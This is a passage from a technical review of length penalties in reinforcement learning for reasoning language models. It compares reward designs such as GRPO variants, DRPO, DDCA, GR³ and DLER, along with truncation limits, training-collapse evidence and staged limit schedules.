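where ρ is the share of correct responses, L is the length of this response and L̄ is the average length of the correct ones. The left-hand part is the credit for being right, which shrinks to nothing as ρ approaches 1. The right-hand part is the charge for being longer than the other correct responses, and it doesn't shrink. With γ at 0.1 per thousand tokens and an average of 3,000 tokens, a correct response of 5,000 tokens gets +0.15 when half the group is right and −0.11 when seven eighths are.

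Peng and colleagues emphasize harder problems. Wrong responses carry no length penalty, so the group average understates the usual length of a correct solution, which they call dilution of the length baseline. In the formula, dilution only scales down the credit for being right, by the factor 1 − γL̄. It can make the credit for a correct response of average length negative only if the penalty exceeds the whole reward.

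Results on easy tests fit the formula. When Peng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO with a linear length penalty, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.2% to 76.1% as responses shrank from 1,683 tokens to 421. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose slightly. Li, Lou and colleagues trained with Arora and Zanette's reward for 800 steps and saw the same contrast. Accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed at about 41%, the same as without a length reward, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 87.2% to 60.5% with α at 0.2 and to 76.0% with α at 0.01. A penalty one twentieth as strong still lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 11 points, which again suggests that GRPO's division cancelled much of α's effect.

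### Length terms on wrong answers

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, by Jungseob Lee and colleagues at Korea University, is the most systematic study of these collapses. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 1,200 steps, with 16 responses per problem and a limit of 8,192 reasoning tokens, and changed only the reward between runs. In their main comparison, a correct response earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short, and they varied the weight of a second length term, applied to wrong responses, from 0 to 0.10.

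The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and average tokens per response. The untrained model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens.

| Step | Correct only, run that held | Correct only, run that collapsed | Weight 0.01 on wrong answers | Weight 0.10 on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
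| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

A run with a weight of 0.05 also collapsed. Across all the rewards they tried, Lee and colleagues report that all eight runs with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six other runs. The two correct-only runs differed only in their random seed.

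Even the run that did not collapse was much less accurate by the end of training, and its MATH-500 score alone greatly understated the decline. It scored 10% on AIME 2025, against 30% for the untrained model, and 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, against 55.3%.

Lee and colleagues explain the collapses by a steady pressure to shorten wrong answers, with occasional explosive updates from groups in which every answer is wrong. Both parts of the explanation have problems. The printed reward for a wrong answer in the main comparison is

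−β × (1 − L/limit)

where β is the weight. A very short wrong answer loses β under this formula and one at the limit loses nothing, so it favours longer wrong answers. The explanation assumes a penalty of −βL, which favours shorter ones. If the runs used the printed formula, the pressure on wrong answers pointed away from the collapse that followed.

The proof of explosive updates contains an error. It correctly finds an advantage of 1 for two wrong responses, but then shrinks the spread of lengths to zero while holding the gap between them fixed, which makes the advantage appear to grow without limit. With two responses, the spread is half the gap, so both shrink together and the advantage stays at 1. In the groups of 16 used for training, it can't exceed 3.87. The length signal is still harmful because it doesn't fade as the lengths converge, but it doesn't diverge. All-wrong groups are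 also uncommon on most problems. By the team's calculation, they make up 2.8% of groups on a problem the model solves a fifth of the time.

The bonus for short correct answers is a simpler possible explanation. All the runs in the main comparison had it, and it produced a collapse even without a wrong-answer term. If each run had a 50% chance of collapsing regardless of that term, all three runs with the term would collapse by chance one time in eight. The count of eight collapses in eight runs against one in six is stronger evidence, but one of the eight, GRPO-LEAD, gives every wrong answer a flat −1 in the paper's list of formulas. Moving it to the other group changes the count to seven collapses in seven runs against two in seven. One of those seven rewards, which deducts 0.3 × L/limit from every response, does favour short wrong answers, and it ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens.

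Training can collapse even with a threshold penalty, as it did in Wu and colleagues' masking experiments. Lee and colleagues also argue that these penalties are safe because their slope is zero almost everywhere, but GRPO uses the rewards themselves, not their slope. Two wrong responses on either side of a threshold still get advantages of +1 and −1. One benefit of a threshold is that the length signal disappears once every response is under it.

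The advice to leave length out of the reward for wrong answers holds despite these objections, because no result favours including it. The mechanism is still unproven, and the evidence comes from one small model, on which the team trained only a small set of added weights.

### Easing the penalty when accuracy falls

Because the correct-only reward also collapsed once, Lee and colleagues propose ACOER, the Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward. Wrong answers get no length term. A correct answer earns

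1 + α × log(1 + 5(1 − L/B)) / log 6

where L counts reasoning tokens. The budget B is 85% of a moving average of correct reasoning lengths, with a floor of 512 tokens. The weight α starts at 0.02. After a 200-step warm-up, each adjustment raises it by 2% if accuracy has held up over the last 100 steps and cuts it by 5% if accuracy has dropped by two points or more. It always stays between 0.01 and 0.5.

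At step 1,200, the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than the untrained model. Its accuracy on OlympiadBench was unchanged at 55.3%, with 46% fewer tokens. Accuracy on the hardest fifth of the MATH-500 difficulty scale fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Some of the reduction in length came from ordinary training, since GRPO with no length reward shortened MATH-500 responses by 26%.

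Any implementation of the formula must cap the ratio, because the logarithm is undefined once L exceeds 1.2 times the budget, a threshold only 2% above the average length. The moving budget is also a doubtful safeguard because it shrinks as responses shrink. Each token saved therefore brings a larger bonus than it would under a fixed limit, until the floor stops the process.

Adjusting α according to accuracy is a more convincing idea, although it has no effect in all-correct groups. Lee and colleagues do not report what each part contributes separately. A fixed correct-only reward also avoided collapse in one of two runs, so a successful ACOER run is weak evidence that the method prevents collapse.

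Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, decide problem by problem whether to penalize length instead. They first trained Qwen3-8B with Arora and Zanette's reward under GRPO, with α at 0.2 and no length term for wrong answers. Accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps. By the end of the run, responses had shrunk to a tenth of their original length and average accuracy over five tests had fallen from 81.9% to 68.5%. Most of the loss came from AIME 2024, where accuracy dropped from 74.1% to 32.1%, while accuracy on GSM8K fell by less than a point.

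Their remedy, GRPO-λ, has three steps:

1. Sample 16 responses to each of the 128 problems in a batch and rank the problems by the share of correct responses.
2. Apply the length reward to the top 20% of problems.
3. Give plain 1-or-0 rewards on all the others.

Training then stayed stable for 100 steps, and the model averaged 83.4% with 47% fewer tokens. This is hard to reconcile with attributing collapse to mostly correct groups, because those are the groups that kept the penalty. Both could hold if the loss appears wherever a particular model has the least room to shorten its responses. Qwen3-8B still solved 94.6% of GSM8K with 250 tokens, which the 1.5-billion-parameter models could not do. GRPO-λ also applies the penalty to only a fifth of problems. A run that penalised a random fifth would show whether it matters which problems are penalised or only how many.

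### Comparing correct responses only with one another

Other corrections change how the algorithm turns rewards into advantages. The most direct is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, so that a small penalty stays small. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a tool-calling task with separate rewards for correct calls and correct format. Over five runs, the model trained without the division never learned the format, while ordinary GRPO got it right 76% of the time. The task had no length reward, but the result suggests that removing the division can leave a weaker reward with too little influence.

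*DRPO* keeps the length comparison entirely among correct responses. For each problem, the method

1. scores every response by its average log-probability per token, which measures how likely the model is to write it;
2. gives each correct response a length value v = 1 − L/C, where C is the maximum response length;
3. weights each correct response by exp(v/λ), divided by the average of exp(v/λ) over the correct responses;
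4. raises the weighted scores of the correct responses and lowers the scores of the wrong ones through a separate term that ignores length.

A smaller λ favours short responses more strongly. The weights are always positive, so a long correct response may be reinforced only weakly but is never penalised.

On a 7-billion-parameter model, DRPO cut the average response from 3,053 tokens to 1,502 with a 2.6% loss of accuracy, while Arora and Zanette's method cut it from 2,975 to 1,841 with a 7.1% loss. Each method is compared with its own underlying algorithm trained without a length reward. DRPO builds on DisCO rather than GRPO, so part of its advantage may come from DisCO. Li, Chen and colleagues report the most accurate checkpoint of each run, which would hide a later collapse in any of the methods.

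Peng and colleagues' method, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), computes one advantage for correctness and another for length:

1. The correctness advantage is the response's own score, 1 or 0, minus the average score of the other responses.
2. Each correct response gets a length score between 0 and 1, using the same sigmoid as Arora and Zanette's reward. Longer responses score higher.
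3. The length advantage is that score minus the average for the other correct responses, multiplied by the share of the group that is correct. Wrong responses get 0.
4. The total is the correctness advantage minus β times the length advantage.

Multiplying the length term by the share of correct responses weakens the length pressure on hard problems. In an all-correct group, the longest response still gets a negative total, but β limits how far below zero it falls. With groups of eight and β at 0.2, one wrong response is enough to keep every correct response's total positive.

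The table applies these methods to Li, Chen and colleagues' group of six. It also includes reward rescaling, which multiplies the reward by a length factor. The DRPO column shows weights, computed with C = 8,000, and the other columns show advantages. DDCA's values are smaller because it doesn't divide the total by a standard deviation.

| Response | GRPO, α = 1 | GRPO, α = 0.2 | DRPO, λ = 0.1 | DDCA, β = 0.2 | Rescaling, α = 0.33 |
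|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | +1.58 | +1.09 | 1.85 | +0.63 | +1.13 |
| Correct, 2,500 tokens | +1.14 | +1.04 | 0.99 | +0.61 | +1.04 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | −0.17 | +0.86 | 0.15 | +0.55 | +0.81 |
| Each wrong response | −0.85 | −1.00 | separate term | −0.60 | −1.00 |

In a group where half the answers are right, a mild penalty under ordinary GRPO has much the same effect as DDCA or rescaling. The methods differ more when nearly every answer is right.

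On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DDCA averaged 68.5% accuracy over four tests, using 4,908 tokens per response. Training without a length reward gave 68.1% with 6,061 tokens, and GRPO with a linear length penalty gave 64.6% with 4,747. Removing the difficulty adjustment, which scales by the share of correct responses, lowered DDCA's AIME 2025 accuracy from 26.5% to 21.9%. Removing the decoupling, so that lengths were compared across the whole group instead of only among correct responses, lowered it only to 25.4%, a difference of about a third of a problem on a 30-problem test. These results therefore support the difficulty adjustment better than the decoupling.

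### Normalising correctness and length separately

GDPO, a method from Liu, Dong and colleagues, normalises the correctness reward and the length reward separately within each group, adds the results and rescales the sum over the whole batch. Their length reward was 1 for any response of up to 4,000 tokens, whether or not the answer was correct. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had an AIME accuracy of 29.8% before training. After 500 steps, its accuracy was 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO.

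Separate normalisation does not protect correct responses from negative advantages. Suppose eight of 16 responses are correct and one of them is the only response over 4,000 tokens. Its correctness advantage is +1 and its length advantage is −3.87, for a total of −2.87 before the batch rescaling. Ordinary GRPO on the summed rewards would give −0.88. GDPO nevertheless trained better, which is a reason to doubt that negative advantages for correct responses explain all of the lost accuracy.

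Giving the length reward only to correct answers helped more. The total in the example becomes +0.12, because the wrong responses no longer receive the reward that the long correct one did not get. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this change raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the starting 55.4%. The share of responses over 4,000 tokens rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. Lowering the weight of the unconditional length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed that share.

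### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting

Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), from Li, Lou and colleagues, multiplies the task reward by a factor that falls with length:

reward = R × 1 / (1 + α × L/L̄)

Here R is the task reward and L̄ is the average length of the whole group. With α at 0.33, a correct response of average length gets a reward of 0.75, and one twice as long gets 0.60. A wrong response gets 0 at any length, so a group with no correct responses provides no training signal about length.

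For right-or-wrong rewards, multiplying the reward by a length factor is equivalent to deducting from correct answers only. With graded rewards, such as the scores a reward model gives to chat responses, an additive penalty lets a poor response make up for low quality by being short, while multiplication leaves it little to gain from brevity. In chat training, Qwen3-8B scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard with 1,178 tokens per response when trained with GR³, compared with 90.6 and 2,343 tokens when trained with GRPO.

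If the length penalty multiplies the task reward, the task reward must not be negative. When a wrong answer scores −1, as in *DAPO*, multiplying by a smaller factor for longer responses moves a long wrong answer's score closer to zero, which rewards it for being long.

Li, Lou and colleagues choose α by testing whether a top-scoring response of average length would keep an advantage of at least zero. In a short calibration phase, they try several values and take the largest that passes in at least 99.9% of cases. They also filter out groups in which every response has the top reward. The test fails in those groups whenever lengths differ, because the factor's curve makes the group's average reward higher than the reward for a response of average length.

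Calibration keeps the advantage positive for typical correct responses, but not for all of them. With α at 0.33 and 15 of 16 responses correct, a correct response gets a negative advantage once it is about 27% longer than average, assuming the others are near the average. With half the group correct, the threshold is about five times the average length.

On a 7-billion-parameter model, GR³ scored 60.1% on AIME 2024 with 7,923 tokens, while GRPO scored 57.1% with 11,079. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, GR³ scored slightly lower than GRPO (41.6% versus 42.4%) but used about a third fewer tokens. Li, Lou and colleagues also tried the Kimi k1.5 penalty, which deducts reward from long wrong answers, but left out the results because training collapsed.

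### A collapse in a shopping app's model

*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* describes the same failure outside mathematics, in a system that predicts a shopper's next search from recent activity. The RecGPT-Mobile team compared six reward designs on the larger model that teaches the small one on the phone, starting every run from the same model. An evaluator scored the quality of each predicted search.

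| Reward | Quality | Serious failures | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 65.5% | 8.5% | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 62 |
| Additive length penalty on every response | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0 |
| Penalty only above a fixed budget, for good answers | 74.0% | 3.0% | 42 |
| The same, with a budget for each input | 75.2% | 2.7% | 24 |
| The same, with an adaptive penalty weight | 75.7% | 2.6% | 20 |
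| Multiplicative penalty with protected ranking | 78.6% | 1.6% | 14 |

The additive penalty seemed to work early in training, with 72.8% quality and only six reasoning tokens. As training continued, the share of responses with any written reasoning fell from 72% to 0.2%. The searches still read well, scoring 0.81 for expression compared with 0.76 from quality-only training, but their score for fitting the shopper's actual behaviour dropped from 0.76 to 0.39.

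Applying the length penalty only to good answers fixed most of the damage. The final design multiplies the quality score by a factthat falls only when reasoning exceeds the input's length budget, and it weakens the penalty whenever a clearly worse answer would otherwise earn a higher reward than a better one. If that isn't enough, the group is scored on quality alone.

These rationales are much shorter than mathematical reasoning, and the quality measure draws on the same kind of judgments that the training rewarded. The comparison still supports rewarding brevity only when the answer is good, in a task where answer quality is a matter of degree.

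### Warning signs in training curves

Average length and total reward can both look excellent while a training run is failing, so the developer needs to plot correctness separately. The published collapses also showed several other signs.

| Signal | Pattern to watch for | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | Halves within a few hundred steps while accuracy still looks flat | Lee and colleagues: two runs below 3,000 tokens at step 400 had lost 7 and 12 points by step 600 |
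| Accuracy on held-out problems | Starts falling while length is still falling | Dai and colleagues: from about step 40 |
| Share of groups with identical rewards | Rises above one half | Lee and colleagues: about 200 steps before accuracy fell; below 0.35 in stable runs |
| Longest response in the batch | Rises sharply although nearly all responses meet the target | Liu, Dong and colleagues: after about 400 steps, as correctness declined |
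| Share of responses with written reasoning | Falls towards zero | *RecGPT-Mobile-V2*: from 72% to 0.2% |
| Separate quality scores | Fluency holds up while accuracy or relevance falls | *RecGPT-Mobile-V2*: under the additive penalty |

The thresholds come from individual projects and will not transfer exactly. The speed of shortening is probably the most useful early sign of collapse. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the run that did not collapse took 800 steps to reach a length that the correct-only run, which did collapse, passed before step 400. Slow shortening does not rule out collapse, though, since the run with a weight of 0.10 shortened more slowly and still collapsed later.

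It also helps to log the share of correct responses that have negative advantages, split by the fraction of correct responses in the group. If all-correct or all-wrong groups have any non-zero advantages, the filter is letting length-only comparisons through.

Once accuracy has fallen, further training with the same reward is unlikely to restore it. None of the collapsed runs in Lee and colleagues' main comparison had recovered by step 1,200. Going back to an earlier checkpoint can still preserve most of the benefit of training. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, a checkpoint from before the collapse matched the original model's average accuracy with 45% fewer tokens.

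## Choosing the limit, the schedule and the training problems

Lowering the length limit is the simplest way to shorten responses, because truncation penalises long ones without any length term in the reward. A low limit has this effect even when developers set it only to save computation. *PAEC* describes a run with a limit of 3,072 tokens, set because computing power was limited, and acknowledges that the limit may have selected against long responses. A tight limit also leaves many problems with no reward, so the outcome depends heavily on the training algorithm and the choice of problems.

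### A 4,000-token limit with no other penalty

*DLER*, by researchers at NVIDIA, makes the most detailed case for using the limit alone. The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on about 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per problem and 512 problems per batch. A correct answer within 4,000 tokens earned a reward of 1, and everything else earned 0. This limit was severe for a model whose responses to AIME problems averaged 13,241 tokens. At the start of training, all 16 responses earned 0 on nearly half of the problems. Under plain GRPO, responses became shorter, but accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. The team attributed the falling accuracy to the optimisation method rather than the penalty, and made three changes to the method.

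**Batch-wise normalisation.** GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The DLER recipe does the same subtraction but divides by the standard deviation of those differences across the whole batch. The table shows the effect when the batch's standard deviation is 0.25.

| Correct within the limit | GRPO: success / failure | Batch-wise: success / failure |
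|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | +3.87 / −0.26 | +3.75 / −0.25 |
| 8 of 16 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +2.00 / −2.00 |
| 15 of 16 | +0.26 / −3.87 | +0.25 / −3.75 |

This change gives groups split evenly between success and failure more influence relative to groups in which one response is the exception. A sound response that hits the limit while the other 15 succeed therefore does less damage to training. With the change, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around three points above GRPO's at the same length.

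The team's explanation is less convincing than the result. The team argues that tighter limits bias the advantages by raising their variance, and reports an average variance of 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. Rewards of 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25, so these figures presumably describe normalised advantages. Normalised advantages have a variance of 1 in a group with mixed rewards and 0 in a group with identical rewards, so the average is the share of problems with mixed results. On that reading, the tighter limit produced more usable groups. The team's proof also compares a normalised advantage with an unnormalised reward, so part of the "bias" is only a change of scale.

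**A higher upper clipping threshold.** Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.28 lets an update increase a token's probability by 28%, rather than 20%, before clipping stops it. Clipping affected about 1% of tokens, but many of them were words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "thus", which often begin a new step of reasoning. When clipping limits how much these words' probabilities can rise, entropy falls and the model explores less. With the higher threshold, entropy fell at first and then rose.

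**Dynamic sampling.** Besides the problems with no reward at the start, nearly 40% of problems later received full reward on every response. When the team left both kinds in the batch, average length settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. When it replaced them, length dropped quickly and then climbed back towards the limit. The team attributes the short plateau to easy problems dominating the batch, but an all-correct group has zero advantages under either normalisation, so it cannot affect length directly. More likely, too few useful problems remained, and dividing by the batch's standard deviation, which the zeros had shrunk, magnified their updates. If 40% of problems give mixed results, the program has to sample about 2.5 groups for every one it keeps. The low limit means each group takes fairly little compute.

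### What the recipe gained and lost

The table gives accuracy in percent, and average length over five sets of mathematics problems. The tests allowed 32,000 tokens.

| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 93.6 | 55.4 | 58.2 | 7,747 |
| After DLER | 94.2 | 55.6 | 60.5 | 2,405 |
| After DA-DLER | 94.2 | 53.9 | 61.2 | 2,167 |
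| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 95.4 | 66.4 | 64.3 | 5,996 |
| After DLER | 95.0 | 63.5 | 65.6 | 2,735 |
| After DLER and merging | 95.2 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 3,237 |

After 450 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 69% less without losing accuracy on any of the five tests. However, the share of AIME 2024 problems for which at least one of 16 responses was correct fell from 83.3% to 75.2%, and the trained model needed 256 responses to get back to 83.3%. *DLER* presents this comparison as a gain, because those 256 short responses took 85 seconds per problem while the original model's 16 took 221. That is a gain for a user who pays by the second, but the drop is more worrying for a developer who plans further reinforcement learning, because a group of responses of the usual size now includes a correct one for fewer problems.

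With Nemotron, the team used a looser limit of 6,000 tokens and an upper clipping threshold of 0.36, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They suspect that public training problems are too easy for so strong a model. The 2.9-point drop may also be partly due to chance. Liu, Yang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.8 points for a 16-sample score on AIME 2024, so the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points.

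The repair needs no further training. It adds back only the largest changes that training made to the model's parameters:

merged model = original model + 0.7 × (the largest 25% of the changes)

If training moved a parameter by 0.010 and that change is among the largest quarter, the parameter moves by 0.007 in the merged model. Parameters with smaller changes return to their original values. Plain averaging of the two models either recovered little accuracy or made responses much longer. The merged model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024 and kept a 46% reduction in length. This recovery is subject to the same sampling noise, but merging takes so little compute that it is worth trying whenever a model trained to give shorter responses has lost accuracy.

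### Does the penalty formula still matter?

*DLER* concludes more broadly that, with sound optimisation, the choice of penalty only moves a model along the accuracy-length frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both measures. The team trained the 7-billion-parameter model using its recipe with each of four penalties (truncation, a cosine penalty, L1-Max and LASER), all with a target of 4,000 tokens. On MATH, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench, models trained with the recipe made up the entire frontier. The model trained with LASER and the recipe was more accurate than the released LASER-D and LASER-DE models, and its responses were of similar or shorter length.

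The experiment gives good evidence that optimisation matters, but weaker evidence that the choice of formula doesn't. With only a handful of runs, some will trade accuracy against length by chance. All four penalties also use a fixed target. The comparison left out rewards that rank responses by length within the group, as Kimi k1.5's does, and rewards that favour short wrong answers, which have the worst record for collapse. When Wu and colleagues compared methods under ordinary GRPO, the Kimi k1.5 penalty lastingly reduced accuracy at long test limits, while truncation allowed accuracy to recover. Nobody has shown that the DLER recipe would fix such a reward.

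Among penalties with a fixed target, though, truncation did about as well as the others and uses the least compute, because generation stops at the target. LASER and L1-Max have to let each response continue past the target to score it.

### Two phases of a shortening run

Wu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with truncation, the Kimi k1.5 penalty, LASER and LASER-D, and saw the same two phases each time. In the first phase, length adaptation, the average training response shrinks from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000 and entropy falls. In the second, reasoning refinement, length stays steady while entropy rises and accuracy usually recovers. Most of the accuracy loss appears during length adaptation, so a developer who judges the run then is likely to underestimate its final accuracy.

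Early gains under a tight limit are a poor basis for choosing between methods. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) compares GRPO with SDPO, a method in which the model learns from its own outputs, under a limit of 4,096 tokens. SDPO's training score rose quickly, probably because its shorter responses fitted within the limit. GRPO improved more slowly but reached a similar training score and did better on AIME 2024 and on AMC 2023, an easier competition.

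### Which problems to train on

To test the effect of difficulty, Wu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each training problem and split the set at a pass rate of 50%. They kept the 16K limit and 4K target of their masking experiments. Training on the hard problems alone collapsed. Entropy rose sharply, responses became very short, and accuracy fell on most tests. In one example, the model no longer double-checked its work. Training on the easy problems alone was the most stable, and accuracy on AIME 2025 was about the same as with the full set, or slightly better.

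They blame the scarcity of correct responses and the large advantages GRPO gives to rare successes. On a hard problem, the rare response that succeeds within 4K tokens is usually one of the shortest, so a large update reinforces brevity along with the solution.

This seems to contradict the evidence that length penalties do most harm on easy problems. But those penalties kept ranking correct responses by length, whereas under truncation a problem that the model has mastered no longer affects the update.

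Hard problems belong in a run meant to raise accuracy if the limit leaves room to solve them. Liu, Yang and colleagues began with an 8K-token limit and fairly simple problems, most of which DeepSeek-R1 answers in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. They added harder problems at 16K, and at 24K kept only about 2,500 hard ones. This last stage brought a large further gain in mathematics. A problem that the model solves eight times in ten with 16K tokens may be nearly unsolvable with 4K, so a developer should measure difficulty at the training limit.

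The difficulty of the training problems also changes during the run. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that methods which select partly solved problems shift towards harder ones as the model improves, and that average response length rises too. It also reports that models often write almost up to the limit on problems they cannot solve. A developer who turns on dynamic sampling should therefore expect more truncation, even if the model's behaviour on each problem hasn't changed.

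Sampling more responses per problem is another way to find rare successes. If a model solves a problem within the limit 10% of the time, a group of eight responses contains at least one success 57% of the time, and a group of 24 does 92% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared groups of 8, 12, 16 and 24 on the easy half. Larger groups shortened responses faster and reached higher average accuracy in mathematics, although responses settled at a similar length for all group sizes. The gain on programming problems was marginal, and pass@8 hardly changed. Larger groups thus made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but required generating up to three times as many responses.

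### Generating only as far as the target

In the masking experiments by Wu and colleagues, stopping generation at the 4K target worked better than letting responses continue and penalizing the long ones. They attribute this to failed responses being shorter, which made length a less obvious difference between success and failure. Early stopping may also help because the model never writes the conclusions that would have come after the limit, so the update can't make correct ones less likely. That would happen if, for example, a correct response were allowed to run to 5,000 tokens and then earned zero.

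The team then set the limit equal to the target for three Qwen3 models: 8K tokens for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 10K for the 1.7-billion one and 16K for a 4-billion reasoning model. These limits were 54% to 77% of each model's average response length on AIME 2025. The training problems were easier, so truncation was probably much rarer than one would expect from those percentages. For two models whose responses were already short, the team allowed 2K tokens beyond the target.

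They also tried a moving target on the smallest model, set at the 90th percentile of correct response lengths. Responses got shorter, and accuracy improved when the test allowed only 4K tokens but was the same or slightly worse with 32K. Training also showed sudden jumps. With a moving target, unlike a fixed limit, a tenth of the correct responses are always too long, however short they have become, so training keeps pushing for shorter ones.

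### Raising the limit in stages

DeepScaleR made staged limits popular. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8K tokens for 1,040 steps, 16K until step 1,520 and 24K after that. The run took 3,800 GPU-hours. They estimated that repeating DeepSeek-R1's training on a model of that size would take at least 70,000, but they assumed about 8,000 steps, several times as many as they used, so shorter limits account for only part of the saving.

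According to Agentica's model page, *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 22.9% to 33% in the 8K stage, from 33% to 43% in the 16K stage, and from 38% to 43% in the 24K stage. The 24K stage starts five points below where the 16K stage ended, so we can't tell from these figures how much it added. The 16K stage also doubled the number of responses per problem, from 8 to 16.

Two controlled comparisons give better evidence. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* compared training at 8K and then 16K with training at 16K throughout. The staged run caught up within about 500 steps of the change and saved roughly 100 hours over 1,000 steps. Liu, Yang and colleagues found a gain in accuracy as well. After the 16K stage, their model scored 56.7% on AIME 2025 with an earlier 8K stage and 51.8% without it. They think the model learned to compress its reasoning during the 8K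 stage. But that stage also used easier problems and added 1,200 steps, so the shorter limit may not explain the whole gain.

The short stage does not have to last until accuracy has fully recovered. In the same study, 1,200 and 1,600 steps at 8K both led to 56.7% accuracy after the 16K stage, while 2,300 steps led to 54.8%. Responses had stopped getting shorter by about step 600.

At the upper end of the range, *MiniMax-M1* (2025) raised the limit from 40K to 48K, 56K, 64K, 72K and 80K. It moved to the next limit once the perplexity of the model's responses, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, had levelled off and the 99th percentile of response length was approaching the current limit. Training ran into trouble late in each stage because wrong responses lengthened much faster than correct ones and reached the limit first. The 99th percentile can therefore approach the limit when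 only wrong responses would use a higher one.

A higher token limit mostly helps on hard problems. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) raised both the training and test limits of a 30-billion-parameter model from 4K to 16K tokens. AIME accuracy rose from 27.3% to 39.0%, but the effects were much smaller on tasks that need less reasoning. Longer responses also help only up to a point. Nohara and colleagues found that accuracy rose with length and then fell among versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to different average lengths. Doubling the test limit from 32K to 64K did not remove the fall, and most responses that exceeded 32K tokens also exceeded 64K.

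### Lowering the limit, or moving it both ways

In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) lowered the limit from 4K to 3K and then 2K, and stated the current limit in the prompt. After each stage, they tested the saved checkpoints on AIME 2022 and 2023, ruled out any that had lost more than 10% of the original accuracy, and continued from the remaining checkpoint with the shortest responses. The table compares this schedule with training at 2K from the start, showing average accuracy and token count over four tests.

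| Starting model | Before training | 2K from the start | 4K, 3K, then 2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8% / 10,355 | 56.9% / 4,650 | 57.4% / 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7% / 5,914 | 61.7% / 3,429 | 63.2% / 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6% / 8,763 | 82.7% / 4,824 | 82.4% / 4,494 |

Lowering the limit gradually worked better for both small models, though it also gave them more training. Only the model that had never had reinforcement learning lost no accuracy, so ordinary gains from training may have hidden the loss from shortening its responses. QwQ-32B could shorten its AIME 2024 responses from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss of accuracy, but its accuracy dropped sharply below a certain length. The 10% tolerance is relative, so it allows stronger models to lose more points, eight at 80% accuracy compared with three at 30%.

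DA-DLER sets the limit by difficulty. The NVIDIA team took models that had finished DLER training and trained them for another 150 steps, with a limit of 2,000 tokens on problems that the model solved more than half the time and 4,000 on the rest. This shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's responses by a further 10% and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's by 15%. The larger model's 1.7-point drop on AIME 2024 is within the noise of a 16-sample score. One possible weakness is that problems can move back and forth between the two limits. If a model solves a problem in 10 of 16 attempts but five of the correct responses take more than 2,000 tokens, only five attempts succeed under the lower limit and the problem counts as hard again.

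Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *SIRI*, moved the limit both ways, on the theory that compression removes redundant steps and expansion then gives the model room to explore. At step t, their limit was

12,288 + 4,096 × cos(2πt/640)

This schedule starts with a limit of 16,384 tokens, lowers it to 8,192 at step 320 and returns it to 16,384 at step 640. After three compressions, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.2% accuracy and 4,744 tokens per response across four tests. A model trained once at 8K and then at 16K averaged 68.9% and 7,714 tokens. The tests stopped responses at 16K, which favours a model that finishes early, but that probably doesn't fully explain how the first model used nearly 40% fewer tokens at similar accuracy.

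The schedules produce very different models even from the same starting point. The next table gives AIME 2024 results for models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which scores between 28% and 30% before this training.

| Schedule | Training limit | Accuracy | Average tokens | Test limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 8K, 16K, 24K | 41.1% | 8,585 | 16K |
| SIRI, after the third expansion | 16K to 8K and back | 43.6% | 10,049 | 16K |
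| SIRI, after the third compression | 16K to 8K and back | 40.4% | 7,093 | 16K |
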